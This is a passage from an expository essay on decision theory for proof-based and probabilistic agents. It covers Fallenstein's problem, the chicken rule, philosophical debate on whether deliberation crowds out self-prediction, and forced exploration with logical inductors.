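Side effects of the choice also don't matter if PA can derive them from the agent's design. For example, the agent in *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* pictures a number before it chooses. In every model where it takes the 10, it pictures a 10 first, so a universe that gave extra utility for picturing a 10 would cause no difficulty. The difficulty arises when the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent's choice, because that is the one thing that sets these worlds apart.

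### Fallenstein's problem

Fallenstein's problem is a variant of the five-and-ten problem with two actions and three outcomes. With 10, 5 and 0 as the utilities of the best, middle and worst outcomes, the universe is:

```
U():
    if A() = 2, return 5
    if A() = 1 and PA proves "A() ≠ 1", return 0
    otherwise return 10
```

Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 0 if PA proves that the agent does not take it, and 10 otherwise.

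If PA is sound, no agent ever gets 0, because PA cannot prove that an agent does not take action 1 if the agent does take it. A program that returns 1 without any reasoning gets 10 if and only if PA is consistent, because PA proves that the program returns 1 and could prove the opposite only if PA were inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, the program gets the best outcome.

Modal UDT takes action 2 and gets 5. Let X be the sentence "A() = 1 → □(A() ≠ 1)", which means that the agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it doesn't. The proof that modal UDT takes action 2 first derives X by Löb's theorem:

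1. Suppose PA proves X. From the code of U(), PA also proves that an agent that takes action 1 despite a proof to the contrary gets 0. PA therefore proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0".
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. PA proves "A() = 2 → U() = 5" from the code, so the agent's search must stop at that proof or earlier. To return 1, the agent must have found a proof that action 1 yields 10 or that it yields 5.
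3. Either of these proofs, combined with the proof that action 1 yields 0, shows that the agent does not take action 1. So PA proves "A() ≠ 1".
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if PA proves X, then X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves X.
5. Since PA proves X, it proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0", as in step 1.
6. If the agent did take action 1, then by X, PA would prove that it doesn't. A sound system cannot prove this falsehood, so the agent takes action 2.

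The argument works whether the agent considers action 1 or action 2 first in each round of its search. Slepnev's 2011 agent, which has an explicit chicken step, also takes action 2.

The models show the same thing more directly. Suppose modal UDT considers action 1 first. In a model where PA is inconsistent, every sentence has a "proof", so the agent's first check, for a proof that action 1 yields 10, succeeds and the agent returns 1. But it gets 0, because "A() ≠ 1" also has a "proof" there. In every model where PA is consistent, the agent takes action 2. The low utility it assigns to action 1 therefore comes only from models where PA is inconsistent.

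Fallenstein points out that the agent's choice is self-consistent. The agent values action 1 at 0, so it refuses the action and never receives a payoff that contradicts the value. A spurious counterfactual in the five-and-ten problem would persist for the same reason. The chicken rule prevents that counterfactual, but here it supplies the worlds that make the value provable.

### Why nothing warns the agent

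When the reward depends on the consistency of PA, an agent may be unable to prove a utility for one of its actions. Slepnev's agent then gives up, and Fallenstein's test reports ambiguous counterfactuals. In the new problem, the test finds nothing wrong:

- PA proves that action 2 yields 5. It does not refute action 2, because the agent really takes it.
- PA proves that action 1 yields 0. It does not refute action 1 either. If it did, it would also prove that action 1 yields 10, and modal UDT would take action 1, contrary to what PA had proved.

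Each action leads to exactly one outcome, so the problem is fully informative. Modal UDT's choice then counts as optimal by Fallenstein's definition, since the definition also gives action 1 a value of 0. A designer who notices a missing utility can try a stronger proof system, but this error is harder to deal with because nothing appears to be missing.

In the comments on *Third-person counterfactuals*, a reader suggested a broader definition, under which an action would lead to an outcome if adding some true sentence to PA as an axiom made it possible to prove that the action implies the outcome, without also proving that the action is not taken. Fallenstein liked the idea and sketched a version of modal UDT that starts with PA and moves to PA+1, PA+2 and so on when the counterfactuals are ambiguous. This could help in the problem that depends on the consistency of PA, but in Fallenstein's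 own problem the counterfactuals are not ambiguous, so the agent would never move beyond PA.

The broader definition would not give action 1 a better value either. Adding an axiom to PA can only remove models, and modal UDT gets 0 in every model where it takes action 1. If the axiom leaves any of these models in place, PA with the axiom cannot prove that action 1 yields 10. Otherwise, PA with the axiom proves that modal UDT does not take action 1.

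Giving the agent itself a stronger proof system is different, because it changes the agent's program and so changes what the agent does in each model. Suppose modal UDT searches for proofs in PA+1 from the start, while U() still looks for a proof in PA. The result now depends on which action the agent considers first:

- If it considers action 1 first, it takes action 1 in every model where PA+1 is inconsistent. A PA proof of "A() ≠ 1" would then give a PA proof that PA+1 is consistent, and so that PA is. PA+1 can therefore prove that PA has no proof of "A() ≠ 1", and that action 1 yields 10. The agent takes action 1 and gets 10.
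- If it considers action 2 first, it takes action 2 in every model where PA+1 is inconsistent. It then takes action 1 only in models where PA proves that it doesn't, so PA+1 proves that action 1 yields 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

Even the order that works is safe only for this version of the problem. Fallenstein notes that one can write an analogous problem for any stronger proof system. If U() searches for a proof in PA+1 instead of PA, an agent that uses PA+1 takes action 2, whichever action it considers first.

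### Agents that check their actions in different orders

These models also cause problems in games whose rules do not mention proofs. In March 2013, a LessWrong user called Karl pointed out that *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* does not specify the order in which the agent checks its actions in step 1. Karl had thought it obvious that the order didn't matter, but then found a Prisoner's Dilemma in which it does. Two agents that differ only in this order, such as Ann and Bob in the previous section, fail to cooperate, although each would cooperate with an exact copy of itself.

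Karl's explanation applies well beyond this game. In a model where PA is inconsistent, the agent takes whichever action it checks first, so the only utility PA could prove for that action is the one the agent gets there. For Ann's defection, that utility is 3, although mutual defection would yield only 1.

For two exact copies, models in which PA is inconsistent don't make the provable utility of defection wrong. If both copies check defection first, both defect in such a model, and each gets 1. Mutual defection also yields 1 in the standard natural numbers, so PA can prove the correct value.

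A reader asked why the agent had to check its actions one at a time, when it could instead go through all the theorems of PA and take action a as soon as it finds one of the form "A() ≠ a". The reader also asked whether two such agents would run into Karl's problem again if they went through the theorems in different orders. The reply was that the players should be able to cooperate if PA can prove that both orders lead to the same action. Otherwise there is a model in which they take different actions, and the problem returns.

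Modal UDT has no explicit chicken step, but it does no better. Suppose Ann and Bob are both modal UDT agents, and Ann considers defection first while Bob considers cooperation first. For each player, defection yields 3 in some models of PA and 1 in others, and cooperation yields 2 in some and 0 in others. PA therefore proves no outcome for either move, and both players take their default actions. If the default is to defect, each gets 1.

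Slepnev replied to Karl that his own claim of cooperation covered only identical agents. He asked whether an agent should cooperate with a version of itself that has an innocent-looking modification, even if it can't prove that the other player won't exploit it. This is a reasonable defence of an agent that won't cooperate with everyone who resembles it. It is less convincing as a defence of Ann, who fails to evaluate her own moves because of what she and Bob would do if PA were inconsistent, not because she decides that Bob is too risky. Slepnev also granted that UDT is essentially a single-player theory, because it looks for perfect copies of the agent's decision in the world. He thought that games with several players probably needed a major new idea. In a later discussion he argued that people should give up hope that game theory will follow automatically from a theory of individual decisions.

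### Is Fallenstein's problem unfair?

One can reply to Fallenstein that a universe should not base its payoffs on what PA can prove about the agent. Slepnev had already set aside universes that reward an agent for having a particular source code, and rewarding an agent based on proofs about it seems similar.

Patrick LaVictoire and Marcello Herreshoff worked out an example that supports this reply. In one universe, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and in the other, it is good if PA proves that the agent takes action 2. In each universe, a program that always returns the right number succeeds, but no single agent succeeds in both if it learns about its universe only by asking what is provable. In a model where PA is inconsistent, the answer to every such question is yes, so the agent takes the same action in both universes. PA can prove this. If PA also proved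 that the agent takes action 1 in one universe and action 2 in the other, it would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. Since every such agent fails in at least one of the two universes, a failure of this kind is weak evidence against any particular agent.

Unlike these universes, Fallenstein's problem is extensional by the definition given earlier, and in that sense fair. Every agent that takes action 1 gets 10 and every agent that takes action 2 gets 5, so the outcome depends only on the action. In LaVictoire and Herreshoff's example, two agents can take the same action and get different outcomes, because PA can prove what one of them does but not what the other does.

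PA cannot prove that the problem is extensional. Fallenstein suspected this but had not tried to prove it. To show it, take one program that always returns 1 and another that returns 1 if PA is consistent and 2 if it is not. Both in fact return 1 and get 10. In a model where PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, both programs still return 1, but PA "proves" that the second does not. There the first program gets 10 and the second gets 0. The optimality theorem for modal UDT covers only provably extensional problems, so it does not apply. Benson-Tilsen similarly excludes the problem by assuming that the universe is "transparent", meaning that PA can prove the true utility of each action. The problem fails this condition because PA cannot prove that action 1 yields 10 for modal UDT. These assumptions explain why Fallenstein's problem does not contradict the theorems, but they do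 not make action 2 a good choice.

Fallenstein contrasts the problem with the "evil" problems, in which the agent could not have done better by choosing differently. Here, modal UDT seems to have had a better action available but failed to recognize this because of how it evaluates actions.

Excluding every problem that refers to proofs would also exclude games against other proof-based agents. FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Suppose modal UDT plays FairBot for the same payoffs as Ann and Bob, and considers defection first. Modal UDT defects in models where PA is inconsistent, so a PA proof that modal UDT cooperates would also prove PA's consistency. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so FairBot defects. PA can formalize enough of this reasoning to prove that modal UDT gets 0 if it cooperates. PA cannot prove any utility for defection, because defection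 yields 3 in models where PA is inconsistent but would really yield 1. Cooperation is the only move with a provable utility, so modal UDT cooperates and gets 0, the worst payoff in the game. Nobody designed FairBot to trap modal UDT. Karl's game is even harder to dismiss as unfair, because its payoffs depend only on the two players' moves.

The charge of unfairness therefore does not settle what modal UDT would get in Fallenstein's problem if it took action 1. X is true, and it states that the agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it doesn't. It is also true that if PA proves the agent doesn't take action 1, then it doesn't. Together these truths imply that the agent doesn't take action 1, so anyone who imagines it doing so has to give up one of them.

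X is a theorem of PA, so a proof in PA can use it to derive a utility of 0. The other truth can be given up because PA cannot prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove that truth only if it also proved "A() ≠ 1". Most people would instead keep the other truth and give up X. They trust PA not to prove falsehoods about the agent, so they conclude that if the agent took action 1, no proof of "A() ≠ 1" would exist and the agent would get 10. The same conflict arises in the Troll Bridge problem, where crossing a bridge is dangerous only for an agent whose reasoning is unsound.

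X is true only because modal UDT evaluates action 1 as it does, and it is false of the program that always returns 1. This is a good reason to side with intuition, since it seems wrong to hold X fixed when asking whether modal UDT should have chosen differently. But a method that gave up X would need some way to decide which theorems about an agent to keep, and PA provides no basis for choosing among its theorems.

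## Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

Many of the failures described so far begin when an agent can prove something about its own choice, and the chicken rule works by preventing the simplest of these proofs. Since at least the 1960s, philosophers have debated a related question about people, which is whether someone can predict their own choice while still making it. Some hold that a rational agent cannot. If they are right, the gap that the chicken rule leaves in an agent's self-knowledge is normal for anything that deliberates.

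### Beliefs that make themselves true or false

A belief is self-fulfilling if holding it makes it true, and self-defeating if holding it makes it false. Someone convinced they will lie awake tonight may worry so much that they do. A student certain of passing an exam may stop revising and fail.

An agent that takes the 5-dollar bill because of Löb's theorem resembles the worrier, but it doesn't need to believe anything first. The worrier can accept the sentence "if I believe that I will lie awake, I will lie awake", still believe that they will sleep, and then sleep. But if PA proves the corresponding sentence about provability, then by Löb's theorem PA also proves that the agent takes the 5.

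An agent's beliefs can also allow more than one prediction of its choice. A walker at a fork may know that she will go left if she believes she will go left, and right if she believes she will go right. As in the five-and-ten problem, PA cannot prove both corresponding sentences about one agent.

Under the chicken rule, any proof that the agent will not take some action is self-defeating, because the agent takes the action if it finds the proof. The student can hold a self-defeating belief and be wrong, but a sound proof system proves only true statements, so it contains no such proofs.

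### The case against probabilities for one's own acts

The philosopher Isaac Levi gave the debate its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two versions of the thesis. On the weak version, an agent making a choice does not assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of its options. On the strong version, it assigns them no probabilities at all.

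Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, words the weak version differently, because an event with probability 0 is not always impossible. He requires every option to remain a serious possibility, that is, consistent with everything the agent is certain of. The chicken rule ensures something very similar. If "certain" means "provable in PA" and PA is sound, every action open to an agent with the rule remains a serious possibility.

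The strong version goes further. Its first prominent defence came from Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, and one of his two arguments runs as follows:

1. An agent chooses the act it likes most. How much it likes an act depends on what it expects to result and how much it likes those results.
2. The probability of the act itself plays no part in this.
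3. A decision model should contain only beliefs and desires that show in the agent's choices and preferences.
4. So a decision model should contain no probabilities for acts.

Spohn's other argument concerns bets. Someone who thinks that rain has a probability of 0.7 should pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains. The ratio of the highest acceptable price to the prize is the person's betting rate, and many theorists measure probabilities this way. Spohn argues that the method fails for one's own acts:

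1. A probability shows itself in a betting rate.
2. An agent that bets on its own act can win by performing the act. It will accept the bet if the net gain is large enough to make that act the best one, and otherwise refuse.
3. Its willingness to bet therefore depends on the net gain and not on the ratio of price to prize, so it has no betting rate for the act.
4. So it has no probability for the act.

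Suppose an agent that would otherwise choose the 10-dollar bill can bet that it will take the 5. If the bet costs 12 dollars and pays 18, the agent should buy it and take the 5, which leaves it with 11 dollars. A bet that costs 2 dollars and pays 3 has the same odds, but buying it and taking the 5 would leave the agent with only 6 dollars, so it should refuse the bet and take the 10.

Spohn's principle also rules out probabilities for anything the agent regards as a sign of its choice. Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem thinks the closed box is 99% likely to be full if she takes it alone and 1% likely if she takes both. If she also thought it 50% likely to be full overall, this would imply a 50% probability that she takes it alone, and the principle doesn't allow her to assign a probability to her own choice. So she can't assign an overall probability to the box being full either.

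Levi's own argument combines bets with the weak thesis:

1. An option is available to an agent only if the agent is not certain that it won't take it.
2. Suppose the agent prefers action a to action b, and its probabilities for them match its betting rates. Someone offers it a bet that pays a prize if it does a. At any price up to the full prize, buying the bet and doing a is better than doing b. The betting rate for a is therefore 1, and the agent is certain that it will do a.
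3. By the first premise, b is then not available.
4. So if agents always had such probabilities, only the best options would ever be available, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to exclude.
5. Those principles must sometimes exclude an available option. So a deliberating agent should not have such probabilities.

The agent choosing between the two bills faces the difficulty in Levi's third step. Once it is certain that it will take the 10, it can no longer evaluate taking the 5 as an option. Levi responds by ruling out the prediction, and the chicken rule prevents it by changing the agent's program.

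### Whether such predictions do any harm

Both betting arguments equate probabilities with betting rates. Rabinowicz grants that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options, but concludes that probabilities can't be equated with betting rates. Offering an agent a bet on its own act gives it a new reason to perform the act, so the offer changes the probability the bet was supposed to measure. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), shows that a bet can also change the probability of something the agent doesn't choose. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake trying.

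Rabinowicz also attacks Levi's second step. An agent may be willing to do a and bet on a together, yet refuse the bet on its own because it doubts that it will do a. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but should not accelerate if they might fail to swerve. Levi replies that the agent chooses the bet and the act together, so this doubt cannot arise. An agent that considered the bet on its own would no longer be deliberating about the act. This answers the objection, but it means the betting rate of 1 reflects what the agent has chosen, not how likely it thought the act was. Levi denies that this rate measures a degree of belief. He allows that an agent could have probabilities for its options without contradiction, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

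The probabilities an agent assigns to its own acts seem to have some use. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent can save time by giving less thought to unattractive options that it is unlikely to choose. These probabilities also help to explain unstable decisions. Suppose a man wants to avoid Death, who has reliably predicted which city he will go to. As he inclines towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so the other city looks better. Some decision theorists model deliberation as an agent repeatedly revising the probabilities of its own options.

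Even if the probability an agent gives to its own choice is useless, it would be odd for the agent to lose it when deliberation starts. Hájek imagines someone who in the afternoon gives a 50% chance to ordering red wine with dinner. If deliberation rules out such probabilities, the person would lose this one on picking up the wine list, although they have learned nothing that counts against it. While still undecided, they can also judge that they are more likely to order the wine than a shot of petrol.

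Hájek's answer to Levi, which applies more directly to programs, is that a rational agent may doubt its own rationality, and even an agent that is certain it will choose well may not know which option is best until it deliberates. An ideal reasoner that saw the answer at once would have nothing to deliberate about. A proof-based agent is in much the same position as Hájek's ordinary chooser, because its code already determines its choice but it has not yet worked out what that choice is.

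Rabinowicz asks what harm a self-prediction does, and one answer is the spurious proof that leads an agent to take the 5. But this harm comes from certainty, so it supports only the weak thesis. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to taking the 10, it can still calculate the expected utility of doing so. The difficulty returns as the probability approaches zero, and the epsilon-chicken rule addresses that case.

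Part of the dispute may be verbal. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018), Yang Liu and Huw Price argue that the thesis holds if probabilities are defined by an agent's dispositions to act, but fails under a trivial extension of this model. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova replies to Hájek that he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis. Vavova introduces it as a claim about taking predictions into account while deliberating, whereas Hájek attacks a claim about having them at all. Price has similarly suggested that an agent may have such probabilities without their guiding the decision. A limit on how predictions are used is closer to what the example of the two bills requires, because the agent goes wrong there when it uses a fact about its choice as a premise in working out what the other bill is worth.

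### Epistemic freedom

In "Epistemic Freedom" (1989), David Velleman defends the opposite of Levi's view. He understands an intention as a self-fulfilling belief, so to intend to go left is to believe that this very belief will make one go left. Evidence normally supports only one of two conflicting beliefs, but the walker at the fork may believe either that she will go left or that she will go right, because whichever she believes will come true. Velleman thinks this explains why the future seems open to someone who is deciding, and the explanation would work even if the laws of nature had already settled the choice.

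James Joyce argued against Levi in 2002 that beliefs about one's own acts are essential to free agency, although they play no part in justifying the acts. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce held that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. In his view, these beliefs are so closely tied to the causes of the actions that they create new evidence, which can outweigh any earlier correlation between the act and the state of the world. Liu and Price see less disagreement between Joyce and Levi than the two sides do. They argue that both philosophers hold that a deliberating agent need not defer to outside evidence about its choice, and that the two philosophers differ over whether to call the agent's resulting view a prediction.

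*Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes prediction from decision. Making a decision gives people a view of their future, but they base that view on reasons for acting, not on evidence of what is likely. In one example, neuroscientists have implanted a chip that controls a volunteer's thoughts, and they say they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. Hearing this, the volunteer can predict the walk without having decided to take it.

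Velleman's account has another problem with deterministic programs. Suppose a program's code leads it to believe that it will take the 10, and it does. Its freedom to believe otherwise depends on the conditional "if it believed that it would take the 5, it would take the 5". Since the code rules out that belief, the conditional is another counterpossible, and evaluating it requires a theory of counterpossibles.

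The chicken rule creates something that resembles Velleman's freedom, since one can consistently add "A() = a" to PA for any available action a. But adding a sentence doesn't change the agent's program, so only one of these sentences is true. The rule is closer to what *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* calls ignorance accounts, on which an agent seems free to itself because it does not know what it will do.

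### An agent that does the opposite of what is predicted

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Scriven imagines a person, the avoider, whose main aim is to do the opposite of what a predictor expects. The predictor keeps the prediction secret, but the avoider has the same information and can repeat the calculation, then do the opposite of what it predicts. Scriven concludes that nobody could predict such a person even in principle, however much they knew and even if physics were deterministic. He thinks the same would hold for a suitable robot.

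In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson reply that Scriven's argument requires the predictor and the avoider to both finish their calculations in the same situation. The predictor has to allow for all the avoider's calculations, and the avoider has to repeat all the predictor's. However much one of them calculates, the other might be able to do enough to succeed, but it does not follow that both can finish together. If two programs each tried to simulate the other in full, neither would ever stop.

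A predictor that searches for longer proofs than Slepnev's bounded agent does can predict the agent's choice, and the agent cannot find the prediction in time to defy it.

Amanda Askell's post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a simpler case, in which Bob sees a prediction of his choice and does the opposite. No prediction shown to him can be correct, even if the predictor knows everything about him and he uses no randomness. The same problem arises if Bob makes the prediction himself. Askell concludes that deliberation limits prediction, a weaker claim than that it crowds prediction out. The limit applies only to predictions Bob knows about. An observer who knows his habit can correctly predict, in private, that he will do the opposite of whatever prediction he is shown.

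An agent with the chicken rule is less contrary than Bob, who falsifies the predictions he sees. If its proof system is sound, the agent never finds a prediction to defy.

### Who can predict an agent with the chicken rule

Levi's thesis applies only to the person deliberating, so onlookers can still predict the choice. Hájek finds this odd, because that person usually has better evidence than onlookers do. With the chicken rule, whether a predictor can predict the choice depends on which proof system it uses, not on who it is. FairBot, which reasons in PA, cannot predict Slepnev's oracle agent, but an onlooker that reasons in ZFC can predict it in Newcomb's problem.

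The agent could predict its own choice if a designer gave it a second module that reasons in ZFC. Rabinowicz describes a similar reading of the strong thesis for people, in which one part of the mind can predict a choice but the part that makes the choice has no access to the prediction. The prediction would do the agent no harm as long as the part that rates its actions never used it as a premise. Benson-Tilsen's objection that the chicken rule sabotages self-knowledge therefore applies to the system that makes the choice, not to everything the agent could know about itself.

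In another respect, the rule restricts prediction more than Levi does. Levi lets an agent predict its own later choices, since it is not yet deciding on them. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), Stephen White argues against a blanket ban on using such predictions in deliberation, because imperfect agents have to plan around their predictable failures. For example, someone who expects to overspend can leave their bank card at home. But suppose an agent will face another choice tomorrow and will then follow the chicken rule with PA as its proof system. If PA is sound, the agent cannot prove in PA today that it will refuse any of tomorrow's options. When it plans for tomorrow, it can work out what each option would lead to, but it cannot prove in PA which one it will choose.

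## Actions of probability zero and forced exploration

Most theories of rational choice use probabilities instead of proofs. Evidential decision theory, for example, rates an action by its conditional expectation:

```
E(U | A = a) = the sum, over every utility u, of

               u × P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a)
```

This is 0/0 for an action that the agent is certain not to take. Benson-Tilsen identifies this as the probabilistic form of the spurious counterfactual problem. A proof-based agent that has proved it will not take an action can also prove that taking it would yield any given utility, whereas the probabilistic agent cannot calculate a utility for it at all.

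A program still has to do something when the division fails. Suppose the program records 0 for any missing value, and the agent starts out certain that it will take the 5-dollar bill. The agent expects 5 dollars from the 5, records 0 for the 10, and takes the 5, as it predicted. If it faces the same choice every day, it will collect 5 dollars every day and never see evidence that the 10 is worth more than 0. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, never raises a probability of zero.

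The agent can behave like this even if it knows the universe program perfectly. It gives probability 1 to both "A() = 10 → U() = 10" and "A() = 10 → U() = 0", because it is certain that it won't take the 10. If it gave even a one-in-a-million probability to taking the 10, the two sentences would get different probabilities. The agent would assign that entire millionth to taking the 10 and getting 10 dollars, so dividing by the probability of taking the 10 would give the right answer. An agent that can read the universe program therefore only needs a probability above zero. An agent that has to learn from experience needs a higher one, because it has almost no data on an action it almost never takes.

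### Four versions of the rule

In the LessWrong post *Troll Bridge*, Demski lists four rules that lead step by step from the chicken rule to random exploration. In the table, ε (epsilon) is a small positive number such as 0.01.

| Rule | When the agent takes action a | What this secures |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken rule | It can prove that it won't take a | The agent's logic leaves a possible |
| Zero-probability rule | P(A = a) = 0 | The conditional expectation for a exists |
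| Epsilon-chicken rule | P(A = a) < ε | The agent gathers experience of a |
| Epsilon-exploration | At random, with probability ε | The agent gathers experience of a |

The chicken rule and the zero-probability rule are very similar if the agent gives probability zero to everything it can refute. If it also gives a positive probability to everything it cannot refute, the two rules apply in the same cases.

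The epsilon-chicken rule extends this treatment to improbable actions because, Demski argues, an agent's conditional beliefs about rare events are likely to be poor. An agent following this rule takes a different action whenever it is too sure which action it will take, so its randomness comes from its own probabilities. Epsilon-exploration instead uses an outside source, such as a physical random number generator.

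Exploration works only if the agent cannot predict it. Suppose an agent explores on every hundredth round and knows the schedule. On all other rounds it is certain that it won't explore, so any action it doesn't favour has probability zero, and dividing by that probability fails again. The agent may also treat the exploration rounds as a special case. It could learn that taking the 10 yields 10 dollars on every hundredth round and still believe that it yields nothing on the rest. Demski and Garrabrant recommend the epsilon-chicken rule to keep exploration unpredictable.

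### The trouble with a threshold of zero

The zero-probability rule conflicts with complete self-knowledge, even though it looks like the natural translation of the chicken rule. Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem uses this rule and otherwise takes the action with the higher conditional expectation. It knows its own program, the universe program and the exact values of its own probabilities, and is certain of everything that follows from them.

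- If P(A = 5) = 0, the rule makes the agent take the 5. The agent can work this out, so P(A = 5) = 1.
- If P(A = 10) = 0, the agent takes the 10 and can work this out as well, so P(A = 10) = 1.
- If both probabilities are positive, the conditional expectations are 5 and 10, and the agent takes the 10. It can work this out too, so P(A = 5) = 0.

Each case contradicts itself, so no such agent can exist. It would have to know a little less about its own probabilities.

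Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed a framework with this feature, partly at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the new result as a "loophole" in that theorem. In the framework, a system can reason about its own probabilities and know each to any finite precision, but not necessarily exactly. If its probability for a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, it is certain of that.

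Benson-Tilsen warns that in this framework the zero-probability rule may only force an action to have an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. The agent can be certain that its probability of taking the 5 is below a thousandth, below a millionth and so on, without being certain that it is exactly zero. This removes the contradiction, because the agent no longer knows whether the rule applies. But the only real number that is at least zero and smaller than every positive fraction is zero, so the agent still has to divide 0 by 0. A fixed threshold such as 0.01 keeps the probabilities large enough to divide by.

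### Exploring with a logical inductor

No program can compute a complete set of probabilities that always respects logic. A logical inductor is an algorithm that approaches this ideal by assigning probabilities to logical sentences and improving them as it computes for longer. Let Pₙ be its probabilities after n steps, and suppose that an agent uses Pₙ to make its nth choice, Aₙ. The agent needs no oracle, because the inductor finishes Pₙ before the agent chooses, and Pₙ can therefore include a probability for each possible value of Aₙ without anyone having run the agent.

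To decide when to explore, the agent can use a sentence Sₙ that refers to its own probability:

```
Sₙ is true if and only if Pₙ(Sₙ) < ε
```

The agent explores whenever Sₙ is true. Suppose ε is 0.01. If the inductor kept giving these sentences a probability of 0.001, they would all be true, and it would learn to raise its estimate. At 0.1, they would all be false, and it would learn to lower it. So the probabilities settle close to 0.01, sometimes just below and sometimes just above, and the agent explores on about one round in a hundred.

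Neither the inductor nor any other reasonably fast predictor can predict when the agent will explore much better than by giving each round a 1% chance. The exploration is pseudo-random, so the code determines it completely, but it looks random to anyone with limited computing time. A predictor with enough time to run the inductor itself can still work out when the agent will explore.

On an exploration round, the agent takes whichever action it least expects to take when exploring. With k actions, it therefore takes each one on at least a fraction ε/k of all rounds in the long run. On the remaining rounds, it takes the action with the highest conditional expectation. A simpler version, the epsilon-chicken rule, omits Sₙ and has the agent take any action whose probability under Pₙ is below ε.

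With the two bills, the agent's conditional expectations approach 5 and 10, and it eventually takes the 10 on every round when it isn't exploring. The same holds for any problem in which each action has a fixed utility and no two actions have equal utilities.

### What exploring costs

A sound proof-based agent never has to act on its chicken rule, but an agent that explores does sometimes take the worse action. If it takes the 5 on a fraction ε of all rounds, it earns an average of 10 − 5ε dollars per round. For ε = 0.01, this is 9.95 dollars, so exploring costs 5 cents a round, or 50,000 dollars over a million rounds. If the agent instead explores on 1% of rounds by flipping a coin to choose a bill, it loses half as much.

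The agent can reduce the cost by exploring less as it learns. If it tries the 5 on round n with probability 1/n, independently each time, it never stops exploring. It will try the 5 about 14 times in the first million rounds, at a cost of about 72 dollars. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the expected number of trials is below two no matter how many rounds there are, so the agent may stop exploring before it has learned much.

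These sums are small because the worst that can happen is a loss of 5 dollars. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski points out that an agent with forced exploration would eventually press a button that destroys the world if that were one of its available actions. With a 1% chance on every round, the probability that it has pressed the button is 63% after 100 rounds and 99% after 459. Lowering the chance as 1/n only delays this. The epsilon-chicken rule is especially perverse here, because the agent presses the button precisely when it is confident it won't.

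Exploration also does little for a choice that comes up only once. Demski and Garrabrant claim that an agent can learn realistic counterfactuals by exploring only if it plays similar games often enough. In a single choice, exploration keeps the conditional expectations defined, but the agent has no later round to use what it learns.

### When a trial misleads

An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from many harmless trials, because an action's consequences may depend on whether the agent took it at random or habitually. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard in a world where everyone occasionally explores. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants a guard who would not steal even with a chance to get away with it. A theft that results from exploration may go well for the applicant, since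 the interviewer may fail to predict it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. The trials don't show that an applicant who steals habitually would not be hired.

Copies of an agent create a similar difficulty. As Slepnev's example of Newcomb's problem showed, an agent may take both boxes if a separate coin flip can change each copy's action. The difficulty also arises when two copies explore independently in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as Ann and Bob's. If they normally defect, a copy that tries cooperating almost always meets defection, so cooperation seems to yield 0 and defection 1. If they normally cooperate, a copy that tries defecting gets 3, which tempts them to switch.

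Whether the two copies explore together depends on the source of the randomness. If both use the epsilon-chicken rule and run the same logical inductor on the same inputs, they explore on the same rounds and in the same way. Cooperation then always yields 2 and defection always yields 1, so they learn to cooperate. This works for exact copies, but agents that are merely similar may explore at different times.

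The self-knowledge that comes with a logical inductor can also weaken the link between an agent and a predictor. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's own inductor. It puts the million in the closed box with probability p, where p is the inductor's probability that the agent will take only that box. The agent knows p as well, so its conditional expectations are:

```
closed box alone:   1,000,000 × p
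both boxes:         1,000,000 × p + 1,000
```

The agent takes both boxes except when it explores. If exploration keeps p at about 1%, the agent gets an average of 10,990 dollars a round. A program that always takes one box would soon get close to a million, because the inductor would learn to expect one-boxing. Conditional expectation usually favours taking one box, since that choice is evidence that the predictor expected it. But this agent already knows the probability on which the prediction depends, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the closed box. If the predictor knew the agent's action, the agent would expect 1,000,000 dollars from taking one box and 1,000 from taking both, so it would take one.

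The examples above don't penalise exploration deliberately, but a universe can be designed to do so, as in one version of the Troll Bridge problem.

### XOR Blackmail

An exploring agent can also do well for a bad reason. In XOR Blackmail, there is a small chance that a disaster has struck without the agent's knowledge. A blackmailer who can predict both the disaster and the agent sends a letter asking for money if either the disaster has struck or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", the logical term for this kind of condition. Suppose the disaster has a probability of 0.1% and costs 1,000 dollars, and the blackmailer asks for 500 dollars.

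Paying does not prevent the disaster. An agent that always refuses to pay loses an average of $1 a round, all from disasters. An agent that always pays gets a letter in every round without a disaster and loses an average of $500.50 a round. Paying still has the higher conditional expectation, because once the letter has arrived, paying implies there was no disaster, for a total loss of $500, while refusing implies there was one, for a loss of $1,000.

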